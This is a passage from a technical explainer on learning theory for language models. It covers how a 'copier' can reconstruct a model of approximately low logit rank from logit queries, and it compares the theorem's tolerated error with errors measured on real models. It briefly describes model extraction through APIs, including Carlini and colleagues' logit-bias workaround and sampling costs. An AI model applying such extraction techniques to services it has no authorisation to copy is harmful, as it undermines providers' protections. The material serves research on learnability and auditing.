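The final statement has the fourth power of O, but its proof uses only the first. For d = 2, T = 10, O = 2 and η = 0.1, the polynomial is about 3 × 10^18. Liu and Moitra's proof required more than 10^6000 queries at each node for the same length, alphabet and error. Even so, a binary model of this length has only 1,023 prefixes, and a copier who queried them all would know the model exactly. The polynomial is smaller than the number of prefixes only once sequences reach a little over 100 tokens.

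An earlier theorem, in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, covered only models that keep a hidden state of d numbers and multiply it by a matrix at each new token. These are exactly the models of logit rank at most d. Real models fit this description only approximately, and the newer theorem allows for that.

### Why the copier still has to choose prefixes

The noisy parity model has a logit rank of 1. Its random bits all have centred logits of 0. With a noise rate of 0.1, the label's centred logits are 1.10 for the correct value and −1.10 for the other, since 1.10 is half the logarithm of 0.9/0.1. Changing the parity of the prefix reverses the sign of every label logit and changes nothing else, so every row is either one fixed row or its negative.

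An algorithm that learned all models of low logit rank from random text would therefore solve noisy parity. The problem is easy with logit queries, because the copier can test each position with a single query and needs no majority vote.

### How realistic logit queries are

At best, some services allow logit queries, although Golowich and colleagues say that such queries reflect the access that common APIs provide. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that in most cases users lack even the output logits. Carlini and colleagues worked around this in their attack by adding biases to chosen tokens, and OpenAI and Google then made that harder.

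A copier can also estimate logits by sampling, but rare tokens require many samples. If all centred logits are between −λ and λ, a token's probability can be as low as e^(−2λ)/O, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to e^(2λ). At λ = 10, this factor is about 500 million.

Raising the temperature, if the service allows it, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. A temperature of 10 divides all the logits by 10, which reduces the factor to e², or about 7.4. The copier then has to estimate the smaller logits ten times as accurately, which takes 100 times as many samples, but the combined factor is only about 740.

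Golowich and colleagues posed as an open problem whether these models can be learned from ordinary sampling without the exponential overhead. They showed that an efficient algorithm for this problem that tolerated exponentially small errors would also learn any function equal to the sign of a short weighted sum of parities. Whether such functions can be learned efficiently from queries also appeared to be open.

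### What carries over from the 2024 algorithm

The copier again selects spanning prefixes for each length, so that the logit row of almost any other prefix is a linear combination of the spanning prefixes' rows with coefficients of at most 2. The copier then generates text one token at a time, keeping a weight for each spanning prefix. To predict the next token, they take the weighted sum of the spanning prefixes' next-token logits and apply softmax.

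With logits, the copier no longer has to reweight the spanning prefixes by Bayes' rule after drawing a token o, as it did with probabilities. The row for the extended prefix ho is the part of row h for continuations that start with o, because both contain the logit of the same token after the same text. If row x is a combination of the rows b, then row xo is the same combination of the rows bo, and the copier only has to change the basis.

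The copier still needs a short substitute for each exponentially long row and a way to stop the weights from growing. Liu and Moitra's solutions to both problems fail for logits.

### Why sampled continuations are not enough

Liu and Moitra's copier can ignore a continuation that is extremely unlikely after every spanning prefix, because any combination with bounded weights of their rows also gives it a tiny probability. Combining logits, however, can make an unlikely continuation likely.

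Golowich and colleagues illustrate this with two logit vectors, (M, 0) and (M, M/2), where M is large. If M = 40, the second outcome has probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the first vector and 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the second. A copier who draws a million samples from each will almost certainly see only the first outcome, and so can't tell the vectors apart.

A bounded combination can multiply both vectors by 1/40, which gives (1, 0) and (1, ½). The second outcome then has probability 0.27 under one and 0.38 under the other. Subtraction can have a larger effect. If the copier subtracts (39, 0) from each original vector, the results are (1, 0) and (1, 20), and the second outcome has probability 0.27 under one and nearly 1 under the other.

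The copier could avoid the problem by sampling from the distribution that each combination produces, but there are far too many combinations to do this in advance.

### Adding a continuation when a check fails

Golowich and colleagues instead let the copier discover the important continuations by making mistakes:

1. For each length, the copier keeps a list of test continuations, starting with one taken from a random text.
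2. They sample many prefixes and query the logits for each prefix followed by each test continuation. They also query the versions with one extra token in between. From this table they select spanning prefixes with the exchange procedure.
3. They draw new random texts from the original model. For each text, they compute the weights that the copy would use while generating it.
4. They check whether the weights for successive lengths also agree on continuations that are not on the lists, using later parts of the same text.
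5. If the predicted logits differ by more than a threshold, they add the continuation that exposed the difference to the list and return to step 2. If every text passes, they stop.

The algorithm by Kakade and colleagues for exact probabilities also adds a test continuation after a wrong prediction. Each addition raises the rank of a small table by one, so the number of additions can't exceed the model's rank. When the logits are only approximately low-rank, small errors can also raise the table's rank, so this argument no longer limits the number of additions.

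The *elliptical potential lemma* provides another way. In a model of logit rank d, each continuation corresponds to a vector of d numbers, and so does a disagreement between two sets of weights. The disagreement's effect on the logits for a continuation is the inner product of their vectors.

Suppose d = 2 and the components of the continuation vectors are between −1 and 1. The weights agree to within 0.001 on every test continuation, and a check fails if they differ by more than 0.01 on a new continuation. If the first test continuation has the vector (1, 0), the first component of the disagreement is at most 0.001, but the second could be large. A check might therefore fail on a continuation with the vector (1, 0.1).

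Once this continuation is on the list, 0.1 times the second component of the disagreement can be at most 0.002, so that component is at most 0.02. For another check to fail, the new continuation's second component must be larger than 0.45. In general, each failure requires a second component more than 4.5 times as large as any on the list. If the disagreement's second component can never exceed 100, the first failure requires a continuation with a second component above 0.00009. Since no continuation's component exceeds 1, there can be at most seven failures.

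The general proof uses a determinant. Let G be the matrix κI + Σψψᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, κ is a small positive number and the sum runs over the vectors ψ of the test continuations. Adding a continuation with vector ψ multiplies the determinant of G by 1 + ψᵀG⁻¹ψ. The determinant starts at κ^d. After n additions of vectors no longer than R, it is at most (κ + nR²/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

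Σ log(1 + ψᵀG⁻¹ψ) ≤ d · log(1 + nR²/(κd)).

When a check fails, some disagreement is small on all the earlier test continuations and large on the new one. With a suitable threshold, ψᵀG⁻¹ψ is then at least a fixed positive amount, so each failure adds at least a fixed amount to a bounded total. This limits the number of failures at each length to about d times a logarithm, even though the number of possible continuations is exponential.

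### Why the KL projection no longer works

Liu and Moitra's KL projection needs a convex set, but the set of distributions built by combining logits may not be convex, because a mixture of two members can fall outside it. One example is the set of distributions over three tokens with logits (c, 0, −c). Setting c to 2 gives probabilities of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), and setting it to −2 gives them in reverse order. Their average, about (0.44, 0.12, 0.44), is not in the set, because the only member with equal first and third probabilities has c = 0 and gives each token probability ⅓.

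The proof that a projection doesn't increase the divergence from the truth therefore no longer applies. The minimisation is also no longer convex, so there is no obvious efficient way to solve it. Golowich and colleagues note that other measures of distance between distributions lead to similar difficulties.

### One linear program for all the weights

Instead of projecting after each token, the copier computes the weights for all lengths of the text so far at once, and repeats this for every new token. Let the text be x₁ … x_t. Write L(hf) for the centred logit of the last token of f when h and the rest of f come before it. For every length s from 0 to t, the unknowns are the weights α_b on the spanning prefixes b of length s. In slightly simplified form, they must satisfy three conditions:

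- The weight on the empty prefix is 1.
- Every weight is between −2 and 2.
- For every s below t and every test continuation f for length s + 1,

  Σ_b α_b · L(b x_(s+1) f) = Σ_b′ α_b′ · L(b′ f),

  where b runs over the spanning prefixes of length s and b′ over those of length s + 1.

Both sides of the equation are predictions of the same logit, that of f's last token after the text x₁ … x_(s+1) followed by the rest of f. The left side uses the spanning prefixes of length s, extended by the token that actually came next, and the right side uses those of length s + 1. The equations and limits are all linear in the weights, so the copier can find the weights efficiently by solving a linear program. It then uses the weights for length t to compute the next-token logits, draws a token, and solves a slightly larger program.

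The second condition prevents the exponential growth seen earlier with fixed changes of basis. Weights within the limits exist for nearly all texts, because the true row of each prefix of the text is a combination of the spanning prefixes' rows with coefficients of at most 2, and these coefficients satisfy all the equations together. The copier solves for all the weights together because fixing them one length at a time could leave no permitted weights for a later length.

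The solution may differ from the true coefficients, but the error in the predicted logits grows only linearly with the number of tokens. The checks established that the two sides of the equation agree to within γ on typical continuations. So if the weights for length s predict the logits to within e, the weights for length s + 1 predict them to within e + γ. The row for the empty prefix is exact, so the error after t tokens is at most about tγ. For a text of T tokens, the total variation distance is at most about T²γ, which is 0.1 for T = 100 and γ = 10⁻⁵.

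However, the programs get large. With 100 spanning prefixes for each length, the program for the thousandth token has about 100,000 unknown weights, while Liu and Moitra's projection involves the weights for only one length at a time.

### Why closeness on average is enough

A real model might be close to low logit rank after typical text but not after strange text. Liu and Moitra's proof can't allow for this, because their copier builds some prefixes step by step and may choose unlikely tokens. If each token were twice as likely in a query as in the model's own text, a particular 100-token prefix could be 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely. Even if the model were close to low rank on ordinary text, its answers to the copier's queries might not be.

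In the newer algorithm, every query joins the beginning of one random text to a middle part of another, with an arbitrary token between them. The number of such combinations is polynomial, and if the average error over them is small enough, all the answers the copier receives are likely to be close to low-rank. The proof therefore only has to assume that the average error is small.

### The required and measured errors

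Golowich and colleagues believe that no earlier work gave a complete learning guarantee for a class of models that could plausibly describe today's language models. The guarantee does cover the whole process, from queries to a copy that generates text. But the average logit error that it tolerates is at most about

η⁹ / (T³¹ · d^9.5 · O⁴).

For d = 500, T = 20, O = 100,000 and η = 0.1, the theorem requires an error below about 10⁻⁹⁵. They measured an error of roughly d^(−0.1) on OLMo2-1b, or about 0.5 at rank 500. Even without the factors for length, vocabulary and accuracy, the theorem would require an error below d^(−9.5), or about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

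Choosing a higher rank widens the gap between the measured error and the error the theorem permits. Multiplying the rank by 10 reduces the measured error by about 21% but the permitted error by a factor of 3 billion. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any real model measured so far, although those models do show the low-rank structure it uses.

Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this and call the work a starting point. They say the permitted error has to shrink polynomially with the text length and the vocabulary size, and they pose as an open problem whether it also has to shrink with the rank. It doesn't in the special case of functions close to a sum of d parities, where a 1991 algorithm by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour gives an error proportional to the original approximation error, whatever d is. The new theorem implies only a weaker version of that result.

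Even if the condition did not depend on the rank, the measured errors would still be too large. Shifting two tokens' logits by 0.5 in opposite directions can change a token's probability from 0.38 to 0.62. If errors of this size added up, the bound on the total variation distance would exceed 1 after five tokens.

Golowich and colleagues also generated text at rank 4,000 with TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Sample texts can show whether a low-rank description retains enough information to produce readable stories, but not whether the copy is close to the original in total variation distance. If a copy only ever produced the same thousand good stories, its output would read well, but its distance from the original would still be nearly 1. A rank of 4,000 is also high for such a small model. The hidden-state description needs a 4,000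 × 4,000 matrix for each token, and one such matrix has about twice as many entries as the original model has parameters.

Follow-up work from 2026 doesn't appear to have closed the gap as of early December. Mehrotra and colleagues repeat the caveat about the approximation error and mention unnamed parallel work that relaxes the conditions. *Lecture 20*, Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture Shetty gave at MIT, reports that a rank of about 10,000 captures much of the structure of the relevant logit matrices. At that rank, the factor d^(−9.5) alone is about 10⁻³⁸. The lecture and *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* use low logit rank as a working hypothesis about fine-tuning and test its predictions by experiment, so they don't require such small errors.
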